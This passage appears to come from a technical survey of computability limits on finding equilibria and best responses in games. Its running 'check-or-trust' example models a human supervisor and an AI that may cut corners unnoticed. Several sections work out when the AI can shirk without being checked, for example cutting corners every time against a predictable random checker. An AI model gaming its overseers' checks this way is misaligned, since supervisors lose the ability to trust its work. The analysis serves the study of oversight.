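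Computing the exact value is harder still. Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor proved in 1995 that it is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains problems outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact value for every succinct zero-sum game, even if P = NP. Debate is a zero-sum game of this form, with possible arguments as the actions and the judge's verdict as the payoff.

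## Computable games with no computable equilibrium or best response

A program can solve any succinct zero-sum game, though it may need exponential time. In some other games, a program can apply the rules, but no program can carry out a winning strategy or a best response, however long it runs. These games all involve something infinite, such as infinitely many actions, infinitely many rounds, or payoffs with infinitely many digits.

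A function is *computable* if some program halts with the right value on every input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some functions are not computable. For example, no program can always decide whether a given program eventually halts.

### Rabin's game

In 1957 Michael Rabin described a game with three moves. Player I picks a whole number *i*. Player II sees it and picks *j*. Player I sees both and picks *k*. Player I wins if *g*(*k*) = *i* + *j*, and otherwise player II wins. The function *g* is fixed and computable, so a referee can always tell who won.

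Let *G* be the set of values that *g* takes. Rabin chose *g* so that *G* is a *simple set*. This means that a program can list *G*, and infinitely many numbers lie outside *G*, but no program can list an infinite set of numbers that all lie outside *G*.

Emil Post had shown in 1944 how to construct such a set. The construction numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and runs them side by side. The first time program *e* outputs a number larger than 2*e*, the construction adds that number to *G*. Only programs 0 to *n* − 1 can add numbers from 0 to 2*n*, and each adds at most one, so at least *n* + 1 of these 2*n* + 1 numbers stay outside *G*. But any program *e* that outputs infinitely many numbers eventually outputs one larger than 2*e*, so *G* contains at least one of its outputs.

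Player II has a winning strategy. Infinitely many numbers lie outside *G*, so at least one is no smaller than *i*. Player II picks the *j* that makes *i* + *j* equal to that number, and then player I cannot win with any *k*.

Suppose a program computed a winning strategy *f* for player II. Then *i* + *f*(*i*) would lie outside *G* for every *i*. Running the program on 0, 1, 2 and so on would list these sums, and there would be infinitely many of them because each is at least as large as *i*. A program could therefore list an infinite set outside *G*, which is impossible. Suppes (1958), reviewing Rabin's paper, called the result "intuitively surprising" because classical theorems guarantee that a winning strategy exists.

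Every number in *G* eventually appears on the list, but no amount of listing proves that a number will never appear. Player II can still guess, for example by taking the smallest *j* for which *i* + *j* has not appeared yet and revising the guess if it appears later. The guesses eventually settle on a winning *j*, but player II never learns that they have settled. A function is *limit-computable* if a program's successive guesses approach its value in this way, with no way to know how close they are. This doesn't help player II, who has to name *j* at some point.

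Rabin also showed that player I can exploit an opponent who uses the same program in every game. Player I can try *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on in successive games, record the replies *f*(*i*), and keep listing *G*. Some sum *i* + *f*(*i*) must be in *G*. Once that sum appears in the list as *g*(*k*), player I can win every later game by playing the same *i* and *k*.

### Finite games with real payoffs

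If a game has finitely many players and actions, and its payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, a program can always find an equilibrium by trying every set of actions the players might use. A program cannot always do this if the payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers, which it can know only through increasingly close approximations.

Suppose a single player chooses between an action with payoff 0 and an action with payoff *x*. With one player, an equilibrium is a best choice. The player must choose the second action with probability 1 if *x* is positive and with probability 0 if *x* is negative. If *x* is 0, any probability is optimal.

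Suppose an algorithm could always find such a probability, and suppose every approximation of *x* it receives is 0, where the *k*th approximation is accurate to within 2^−*k*. The algorithm must eventually report the probability to within 1/4. By then it has read at most the first *n* approximations, for some *n*, and these fit both *x* = 2^−*n* and *x* = −2^−*n*. If it reports at least 1/2, the true probability is at least 1/4, which is wrong for the negative value. If it reports less than 1/2, the true probability is below 3/4, which is wrong for the positive value. So the algorithm fails on at least one of these games.

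Each game still has a computable equilibrium. For any given *x*, one of two trivial programs, "always choose *x*" or "never choose *x*", is correct, but no general method can determine which. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) proves that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium in which all players use computable strategies, but that no single algorithm finds an equilibrium of every such game.

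*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) explains that the existence of a computable equilibrium follows from a theorem of logic. The computable real numbers satisfy the same statements about addition, multiplication and order as the real numbers. "This game has an equilibrium" is such a statement. Nash's theorem proves it for the real numbers, so it is also true for the computable ones.

For the other half, Prasad showed that there is a computable sequence of games whose equilibria do not form a computable sequence. One can build such a sequence from the single-player choice. Let *A* be the set of numbers *n* for which program *n*, run with its own number as input, halts with output 0, and let *B* be the set for which it halts with any other output. In game *n*, let *x* be 2^−*t* if program *n* halts with output 0 after *t* steps, −2^−*t* if it halts with another output after *t* steps, and 0 if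 it never halts. Running program *n* for *m* steps gives *x* to within 2^−*m*, so the payoffs are computable.

An algorithm that solved all these games would choose *x* with probability 1 whenever *n* is in *A*, and with probability 0 whenever *n* is in *B*. It could therefore sort all numbers into two groups, one containing all of *A* and the other all of *B*. No program can do this, so logicians call *A* and *B* *recursively inseparable*. To see why, suppose program *k* always halts with output 0 or 1, and outputs 1 for numbers in *A* and 0 for numbers in *B*. If it outputs 0 when run on *k*, then *k* is in *A*, so it should have output 1. If it outputs 1, then *k* is in *B*, so it should have output 0.

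*How Incomputable is Finding Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2010) works out how much outside help a program would need to find an equilibrium. To find a pure equilibrium when there is one, the program needs finitely many answers to questions of the form "Which of *a* ≥ *b* and *b* ≥ *a* is true?", where either answer is acceptable in a tie. To find mixed equilibria, it needs a strictly stronger operation called *robust division*. For 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, this returns *a*/*b* if *b* is positive and any number between 0 and 1 if *b* is 0.

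Finding an equilibrium can require division, as in this version of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins *a* from the second if both show heads, *b* − *a* if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If both amounts are positive, the second player must show tails with probability *a*/*b* at equilibrium, so finding the equilibrium means computing *a*/*b*. This game is zero-sum, and Pauly found that neither restricting attention to zero-sum games nor looking for correlated equilibria makes the problem easier, although both help when payoffs are rational.

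The problem arises only if a game may have several equilibria. Crook and Pauly (2021) showed in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* that if there is only one, as in check-or-trust, a program can compute it to any precision. A program can also find an equilibrium of any finite game if it may erase its output and start again finitely many times. In the single-player choice, it would answer "choose *x*" and switch if *x* turned out to be negative. Randomised programs can succeed with positive probability, but either nobody can calculate a lower bound on that probability or a wrong guess may go unnoticed forever.

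Prasad also showed that approximate equilibria are computable, because a program can round the payoffs slightly and solve the rounded game. In check-or-trust, the human's best response changes from trusting to checking when the AI's probability *q* of cutting corners passes 1/4. If the human can only estimate *q* more and more precisely, finding a best response is the same problem as the earlier choice between 0 and *x*, with *x* = 4*q* − 1. No program can always find an exact best response from such estimates, but a program can find a response that is at most slightly worse.

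### Infinitely many actions

*Backward induction* solves a game by finding the last player's best reply to every earlier move and then working back to the start. *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria* (Tashiro, 1997) constructs a two-move game that no program can solve this way. Player 1 picks a whole number *x*, and player 2 sees it and picks *y*. Player 2 loses *x* if *y* encodes a complete record of program *x* halting on input *x*, and loses *x* + *y* + 1 otherwise. A program can check such a record, so the payoffs are computable.

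If program *x* halts when run on its own number, player 2's best reply is a record of the run, which costs *x*. If it never halts, the best reply is 0, which costs *x* + 1. A program that computed best replies could therefore decide whether any given program halts on its own number, by checking whether the reply is a valid record. If the players instead choose at the same time, and player 1 has matching costs, (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium and a program can check whether any other pair is one.

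Tashiro's *Computability of Nash Equilibrium* (2003) shows that Nash equilibria can also be impossible to recognise, a question Tashiro had earlier left open. It describes a game with computable payoffs that has equilibria, but no program can list them or decide whether a given pair of actions is one. Confirming an equilibrium means ruling out infinitely many deviations. Each individual equilibrium is still computable, since it is a pair of actions that some program prints. For some simple payoffs, such as polynomials with rational coefficients that have an upper bound, a program can recognise the equilibria.

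Infinite play can have the same effect as infinitely many actions. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games*, studied games in which players take turns forever, choosing from a finite set each time, and the whole sequence of choices determines the winner. They found that winning strategies get further from computable as the condition for winning becomes more complex.

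### Opponents to which no program responds best

Even if an AI system knows exactly which program a person is following, it may have no computable best response in a game that repeats forever. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for players who care about their long-run average payoff. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved it for a large class of games with *discounting*, in which each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

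A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold it by sticking to one action. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, proved that when long-run averages matter, a two-player game has an opponent program with a best response, but no computable one, exactly when the responding player can earn more than its minmax payoff in some cell of the table. Check-or-trust meets this condition, because the human can hold the AI to 0 by checking every time, while the AI can earn 1 from an undetected shortcut.

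When their method is applied to check-or-trust, the human trusts the AI unless it has failed a test. Test *t* takes place in round 2^*t* (rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). To pass it, the AI must cut corners if *t* is in *A* and comply if *t* is in *B*. If *t* is in neither set, either action passes.

The human does not need to know the right answer during the test. In later rounds, the human runs program *t* on its own number for more and more steps. If the program halts and shows that the AI's action was wrong, the human checks in every round from then on. In each round, the human simulates finitely many programs for finitely many steps, so this strategy is computable.

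An AI that passed every test could cut corners in all the other rounds, and the human would never check. Its long-run average would be 1, the most it can earn, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. This strategy is a well-defined function, so a best response exists. If the AI fails a test that matters, the punishment phase limits its long-run average to 0.

Every AI program fails at least one of these tests. If a program passed them all, someone could simulate it against the human up to round 2^*t* and see whether it cuts corners in that round. Repeating this for every *t* would separate *A* from *B*, which no program can do. So every AI program earns an average of at most 0 against this human, even though a non-computable strategy would earn 1.

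The AI can predict the human's next move by running the human's program. But its payoff also depends on whether the human will ever punish its current action, and no program can predict that in general. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has no way to punish, so a player who knows the opponent's next move can always earn the maximum of 1. Every program therefore has a computable best response. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, proved a stronger result for matching pennies, where punishment is also impossible. A single program eventually wins every round against any polynomial-time opponent. It predicts the opponent's moves using the first program on a list, and switches to the next program whenever it loses.

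For some opponents, there is no best response of any kind. Suppose the human checks every round until the AI first cuts corners, in round *t*, and afterward checks only one round in every *t* + 1. The AI can then earn a long-run average of *t*/(*t* + 1) by complying in the checked rounds and cutting corners in the rest. Waiting one more round before first cutting corners always raises this average, but if the AI waits forever, it earns 0.

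The human's strategy with the tests is a poor one, since the AI could cut corners in almost every round. But Dargaj and Simonsen also built such tests into Nash equilibria. Suppose the human always trusts and the AI cuts corners in every fifth round. The human averages −0.8 and the AI averages 0.2. If the AI cuts corners more often, the human checks forever, which holds the AI to 0. If the human checks, the AI cuts corners forever, which holds the human to −1. Neither can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. Adding the tests in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on leaves the averages unchanged. The strategies still form an equilibrium, and the human's is still computable, but the AI's no longer is.

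The version without tests gives the same payoffs, and both of its strategies are computable. The folk theorem, a standard result, provides a computable equilibrium for every pair of rational average payoffs that the players can reach together and that gives each at least its minmax payoff. Repeated games therefore have computable equilibria. But a guarantee that assumes the AI will respond optimally to whatever program the human follows may assume something impossible.

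Fortnow and Whang showed that the opponent can run in polynomial time and limit each punishment to a finite period. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. Their opponent divides the game into phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. In each phase, it picks a program, an earlier test round, and a number of steps. If the program would have taken exactly that many steps to output the move the player made in the test round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates.

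Whatever program the player uses, it fails the opponent's test in infinitely many phases. The player earns at most 1 per round in those phases and at most 4 per round before them, so its average at the end of each such phase is at most about 2.5. The long-run average is the lowest level to which this average keeps returning, so it is at most 2.5. A non-computable player can earn 4 by making, in each test round, the move that the program being tested would not make. No program can do this, because when it is the one being tested, it would have to make a move other than its own. Each failed test lowers the player's payoffs for only one phase, so early mistakes do not explain the shortfall.

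### Removing the infinities

These non-computability results largely do not apply to real interactions between a person and an AI system, because no such interaction lasts forever, offers infinitely many actions or has payoffs known to infinitely many digits. However, removing these infinities often leaves a problem that is computable but still takes a very large amount of computation to solve.

In a finite game whose payoffs are fractions, such as those a developer types into a computer, the only remaining obstacle is running time. If the payoffs are measurements, two players with slightly different measurements may choose different equilibria. In the file-format game, for example, suppose the payoff for matching on the second format is 1 + *x* instead of 1. If *x* is close to 0 and each player picks the format that looks better on its own estimate of *x*, a tiny difference between the estimates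 can leave both with nothing.

Rabin's game becomes easy for player II if *k* has an upper limit *K*. Player II can then compute *g*(0) to *g*(*K*) and choose a *j* that avoids all of them. Limiting only *i* is not enough. If *i* can be at most *N*, a winning strategy is a list of *N* + 1 replies. For each *N* some program prints a correct list, but no single program can do so for every *N*, since it would compute a winning strategy for the original game.

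If a repeated game ends after a known number of rounds, the AI can try every sequence of its own actions against the human's program and keep the best. In check-or-trust, the number of sequences doubles with each extra round. Even if the length isn't known in advance, the whole game tree is finite when every possible course of play ends and each move has finitely many options, so a program can explore it all. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Unbounded Games* (2012) gives a general formula that extends backward induction to these games. A human can still set tests in a finite game by using problems the AI could solve, but not before it has to act.

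Discounting makes near-best responses computable even if the game never ends. Suppose each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. The rounds after the 44th make up less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so an AI that plans only the first 44 rounds comes within 0.01 of the best possible payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, though it would have to compare about 18 trillion sequences. Exact best responses can still be non-computable, as Nachbar and Zame proved. When payoffs are long-run averages, this method fails because no finite number of rounds affects the average. In that setting, Fortnow and Whang's opponent keeps every program far from the best payoff, and their result also covers discounted games as the discount factor approaches 1.

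Limiting the human's memory removes the problem more thoroughly. The tests work only if the human can remember the AI's action in round 2^*t* for as long as program *t* takes to halt. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that if the human's behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds, then under discounting the AI has a best response that depends only on the same rounds. If the human remembers ten rounds of check-or-trust, there are about a million possible recent histories, which standard planning methods can handle.

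This assumes that the AI knows which strategy the human is using. If it knows only the probability of each of several such strategies, it must plan while working out which one the human is using. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that this is as hard as planning in an environment whose rules are partly hidden, and concludes that it is intractable.

An AI system built to deal with many people and situations would also need a method that works for more than one kind of opponent. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, considered two players who each know the other's algorithm. Rational play is possible for many classes of games and opposing algorithms, but no single algorithm is rational for all of them.

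## Whether two agents can predict each other

To choose a best response, an AI system has to predict what a person will do, while the person may be trying to predict the AI. Even knowing the other player's exact program does not end this regress.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the other player wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If the matcher shows heads and the other player predicts this, the other player shows tails. But if the matcher predicts that, it shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. Assuming that the matcher shows tails leads to the same kind of contradiction, so at least one program must either predict wrongly or fail to play its best response.

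A program could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. But *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that if the opponent does the same, both programs go into an infinite loop. Unlimited computing power does not help, and neither does a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program halts. A program with this device could predict ordinary programs, but it could not always predict an opponent that also has the device.

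Mixed strategies remove the contradiction. If both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, each can know the other's probabilities without knowing which side the other will show. But this does not explain how the players learn those probabilities.

### Learning to predict from experience

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who repeat a game forever will learn to predict each other under one demanding condition. The players see each other's past actions and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be using. Each player updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after every round and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Each prior must assign some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is really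 using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*. If it holds, the players' predictions become accurate, and from some round on the players act almost as they would at an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A small grain of truth is enough because strategies that predict badly lose weight with every round. If the true strategy starts with weight *w*, the total expected prediction error over the whole game is at most ln(1/*w*), where error is measured by relative entropy (how far one probability distribution is from another). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard bound. For a weight of one in a million, the bound is about 14, so the predicted probability of an action can be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 700 rounds on average.

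The theorem assumes that players see each other's actions, which is often not true when a person supervises an AI system. In check-or-trust, a human who trusts may never find out whether the AI cut corners. Bayesian players with a grain of truth who see only part of what happens are guaranteed only a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each player responds best to beliefs that its own observations do not contradict. Those beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently.

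The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because each player's best response must be among the strategies the other considers possible. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example where this condition holds. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round *t*, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

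Adding the missing best response to the list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may then be missing too. Listing every computable strategy also fails, because a best response to a computable strategy can be uncomputable. A prior cannot give every possible strategy a positive probability, because there are too many. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

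### Limits on learning to predict

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that some natural requirements on such a set conflict. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result with four requirements:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set includes simple variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.
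- For every randomised strategy, the set includes a deterministic one that only chooses actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has an ε-best response in the set.

No set of strategies meets all four conditions in repeated games like matching pennies, where no action is weakly dominant and no single action guarantees a player its minmax payoff. Any best response for the matcher has a deterministic version that chooses only actions the original might choose and is just as good given the matcher's beliefs. The set also includes an opponent that always shows the opposite coin to this version, so the matcher loses every round. But the matcher is supposed to learn to predict this opponent, and if it could, it would win every round. The result does not apply to check-or-trust, because always checking guarantees the human its minmax payoff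 of −1.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a limit that applies whatever the players believe and however they learn from each other's actions. They start with a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action, such as matching pennies. Before play begins, they add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff, and each player sees only its own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational and discount future payoffs by any amount. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, the probability is one that at least one player never learns to predict the other, even approximately, and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

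The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose that checking costs the human 1.0003 instead of 1 in check-or-trust, and the AI does not know this. The human is willing to randomise only if they predict that the AI will cut corners with probability exactly 0.250075. Their prediction depends on the history of play, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so there are only finitely many predictions they could make. If the cost is drawn from a continuous distribution, the threshold it sets has zero probability of matching any of them, so the human will either check or trust with certainty. The AI will also choose one action with certainty. But no pair of certain actions is an equilibrium, so at least one player must be predicting badly in every round.

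The proof for players who plan ahead requires their interests to be almost exactly opposed. In check-or-trust, patient players can avoid the problem by settling into a fixed pattern that both can predict perfectly, such as the equilibrium in which the AI cuts corners every fifth round. However, normally distributed random amounts can turn any finite game into one that the theorem covers, so there is always some chance that prediction fails.

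An outside observer might not notice the failure, because the players' average behaviour can still approach the equilibrium probabilities, as it does under Hedge.

The theorem also requires perfectly rational players, because a player who accepts a slightly worse action can randomise when it is only nearly indifferent between actions. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of this kind. They test a hypothesis about their opponent against recent play, replace it if it fails, and play ε-best responses to their current beliefs.

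### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way for programs to predict each other without contradiction. They imagine a device called a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can themselves call the oracle. Given a program *M* and a fraction *p*, the oracle returns 1 if *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return either answer and may choose at random.

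Allowing the oracle to answer randomly when the probability is exactly at the threshold prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, the program also outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

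The same thing happens in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher asks the oracle whether the second player will show heads with probability greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is 1. The second player asks the same question about the matcher, and shows tails if the answer is 1. If the oracle always answered 1 to the matcher, the matcher would always show heads, so the second player would always show tails and the oracle's answer to the matcher would be wrong. Always answering 0 leads to a similar contradiction. So the oracle must give the matcher random answers, which it may do only if the second player shows heads exactly half the time. This requires the second player to receive random answers too, so the matcher must also show heads exactly half the time. Each player then predicts the other correctly and plays a best response, so together they play the Nash equilibrium.

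For other games with two actions per player, a player can build an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the expected payoffs of its two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when *u*₁ is greater than *u*₀, so the player can choose the better action by asking the oracle one question. In check-or-trust, the human's auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability 0.375 + *q*/2, which rises above 1/2 when the AI cuts corners more than a quarter of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose this way are at a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions consistently.

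The oracle does not make equilibria easier to compute. Anyone who could quickly work out its answers could use them to find Nash equilibria, so the PPAD-hardness results apply to the oracle as well. A game can have a different reflective oracle for each of its equilibria. In the file-format game, one oracle leads both players to the first format, another leads both to the second, and a third leads them to choose at random. Giving both players the same oracle therefore amounts to assuming that they have already agreed on an equilibrium.

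The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues later showed that at least one is limit-computable, by describing a search that approaches it in stages. Stage *k* covers only the first *k* questions, runs each program for at most *k* steps, and looks for consistent answers whose probabilities are multiples of 2^−*k*. If the search cannot extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others.

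The search revises each stage only finitely many times, so its answers eventually settle, but a player who stops it early can't know how accurate the answers are. The number of possible sets of answers also grows very fast, reaching about 10^30 at stage 10 alone. No program can compute the answers to a known accuracy, because another program could then compute the prediction about itself and do the opposite.

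### A large class with a grain of truth

Reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem. The solution uses the class of all strategies that a program can carry out by tossing coins and calling one fixed oracle, which includes every computable strategy. A Bayesian player's beliefs about the class combine its strategies into a weighted average, which a program with the oracle can also compute. Such a program can then find a best response by using the oracle to compare the long-run values of the available actions and to break exact ties, so the best response is also in the class.

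Wyeth and colleagues proved that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with beliefs over this class. In any infinitely repeated game whose payoffs are computable and known to the players, they almost surely reach a round after which they play nearly as they would at an ε-Nash equilibrium.

This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem because the class does not meet the theorem's requirement about deterministic strategies. The class contains a randomised strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle for the action of program *t* on a list of all programs and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so in at least one round it chooses an action that the randomised strategy would never choose in that round.

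Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because the payoffs here are computable and cannot vary by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, so the players are willing to randomise. The result depends on these exact ties, which Foster and Young's players almost never face.

If the players do not know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is no longer enough for Bayesian players. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players unknowingly play matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second player always shows heads and wins only a third of the time. The second player could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads. But it starts out nearly certain that any change would leave it with nothing forever, so it never tries anything else and never discovers its mistake.

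*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem by making players explore. Each player draws a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. The result holds for every ε above zero and every computable game, even if players do not initially know that other players exist, and the strategies are limit-computable.

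The theorem does not bound the number of rounds before this guarantee holds, and there is no known point at which the players can stop computing within a round. The guarantee also compares strategies only from the present onward, so it ignores earlier losses. If exploration does so much damage that every available action becomes worthless, every action counts as a best response.

### Agents that also predict themselves

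In the work described so far, each player treats its own choice as separate from the world it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues developed a framework called MUPI in which agents also predict their own actions. Each agent holds beliefs over possible *universes*, which describe the agent and its surroundings together. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

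This matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (0.6 each for cooperating, 0.2 each for defecting, and 1 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *r* that the other player will make the same choice it does. It then expects 0.6*r* from cooperating and 0.2*r* + (1 − *r*) from defecting, so it cooperates if *r* is greater than 5/7. Against an exact copy of itself, *r* is 1, so it cooperates. At a Nash equilibrium, however, even identical players defect, because each treats the other's action as fixed.

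MUPI has its own version of the grain of truth problem, because an agent's beliefs must include universes that contain other agents reasoning in the same way. One solution extends reflective oracles. Another is the *reflective universal inductor*, a new method of prediction that works even in universes where other agents use the same method. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it exists.

They also define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent responds best to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it, and its observations do not contradict those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent responds best given the actual similarities. In repeated games, agents with a grain of truth come to play close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they need further conditions to reach an embedded equilibrium.

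Cooperation of this sort is more plausible between copies of one AI model than between a model and a person. The agents' priors give more weight to universes with short descriptions, and a universe has a shorter description if its agents resemble each other, so an agent may start out expecting more similarity than there is. Even when copies are right to expect cooperation from each other, that cooperation may not benefit the people they deal with.

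### Bad equilibria and separate oracles

Players who predict each other perfectly can still end up at a bad equilibrium. Suppose two players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma above count each round 90 per cent as much as the one before. Each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will cooperate until someone defects, and a 95 per cent chance that the other will always defect. Trying cooperation has an expected value of 0.201, on the same scale as the payoffs for one round, while defecting from the start has an expected value of 0.204, so both defect forever. Their beliefs contained a grain of truth, their predictions are now correct, and permanent defection is an equilibrium. If each had initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the other would cooperate until someone defected, both would have cooperated forever.

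A person and an AI system also have no obvious way to share a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is only one model of how it might stop. If the players use different oracles, they can fail even when each oracle is consistent by itself. In the file-format game, the person's oracle might select the first format while the AI's selects the second. A strategy that relies on one oracle may also fall outside the class defined by the other, so the players could lose the grain of truth.

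If the person follows some computable strategy, an AI with beliefs over the class of such strategies can still learn to predict them. But the person may not be playing a best response to the AI, so the result need not be an equilibrium. For example, someone who checks a random fifth of the AI's work, whatever happens, is easy to predict. In check-or-trust, an AI that learns this will cut corners every time.

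## Players whose strategies are programs with limited running time

Most of the results so far measure the computation needed to find an equilibrium but ignore the computation players need to carry out their strategies. Real players have to compute every move with limited time and memory. Under these limits, some games no longer have any equilibria, while others gain cooperative ones.

### Paying for computation

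Suppose a player earns $2 for correctly saying whether a given number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. In ordinary game theory, the best choice is to work out the answer, however long the number is. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use this example in *Algorithmic Rationality* to motivate *machine games*, in which each player chooses a program and the payoffs depend on both the programs' outputs and the resources they use, such as time, memory or random bits. If computing time reduces the payoff, declining becomes the best response once the number is long enough.

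Nash's theorem does not carry over to machine games. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose a player has 1 point deducted for running a program that always makes the same move, and 2 points for running one that randomises. Against any opponent, a mixture's score before deductions is an average of the fixed moves' scores, so at least one fixed move scores as much as the mixture and has a smaller deduction. So neither player can randomise at an equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one would do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the same argument works for any extra deduction for randomising, however small.

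Check-or-trust also no longer has an equilibrium if randomising lowers the human's payoff, even if only the human's payoff is affected, because the game has no equilibrium in which the human always checks or always trusts. Such a penalty is plausible, since people are bad at randomising. Halpern and Pass cite a study of professional tennis that found servers switch between serving left and right too often.

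A small penalty for randomising matters little if an approximate equilibrium is good enough. If randomising lowers a player's payoff by 0.02 compared with a fixed move, two players who choose rock, paper and scissors equally often can each gain only 0.02 by switching to a fixed move.

Penalizing running time can have the same effect as penalizing randomness. A program that tosses a fair coin *T* times can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*T*, so it can never produce exactly 1/3. If steps are penalized only after the first 10,000, rock-paper-scissors again has no exact equilibrium, although programs can come extremely close to one. Check-or-trust avoids this problem because two coin tosses give a probability of exactly 1/4.

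Halpern and Pass call a game *computationally cheap* if the payoffs do not depend on the resources the programs use. Every such game has an equilibrium in programs if the players' private information and possible outputs are finite and a program can compute the game's payoffs and probabilities. An equilibrium also exists when computation lowers payoffs, if each player has finitely many deterministic programs and can choose among them at random without penalty. Each program then acts like an ordinary action with the penalty for running it subtracted from the payoff, so Nash's theorem applies.

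In these games, running a program lowers a player's payoff, but working out which program is best does not. Even when an equilibrium exists, the players still have to find it.

### An arms race without an equilibrium

One can require every program to run in polynomial time instead of penalizing computation. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, construct a two-player zero-sum game that has no equilibrium under this rule. Polynomial time only makes sense for inputs of growing size, so their game is a sequence of games, numbered by *n*. A strategy is a single program that plays all of them. The number of steps it takes in game *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*. At an equilibrium, no player can gain more than a *negligible* amount by switching programs, meaning an amount that shrinks faster than 1 over any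 polynomial in *n*. Without this allowance, a player trying to guess a secret key could always gain a little by making one more guess.

In game *n*, each player receives about log₂ *n* puzzles based on a one-way function *f*. In the *i*th puzzle, the player sees only the value of *f* on a hidden random string of *i* log₂ *n* bits and must find any string that gives the same value. Trying every string takes about *n*^*i* steps. When *n* is 1,024, that is roughly a thousand, a million and a billion steps for the first three puzzles. The player who solves more puzzles wins.

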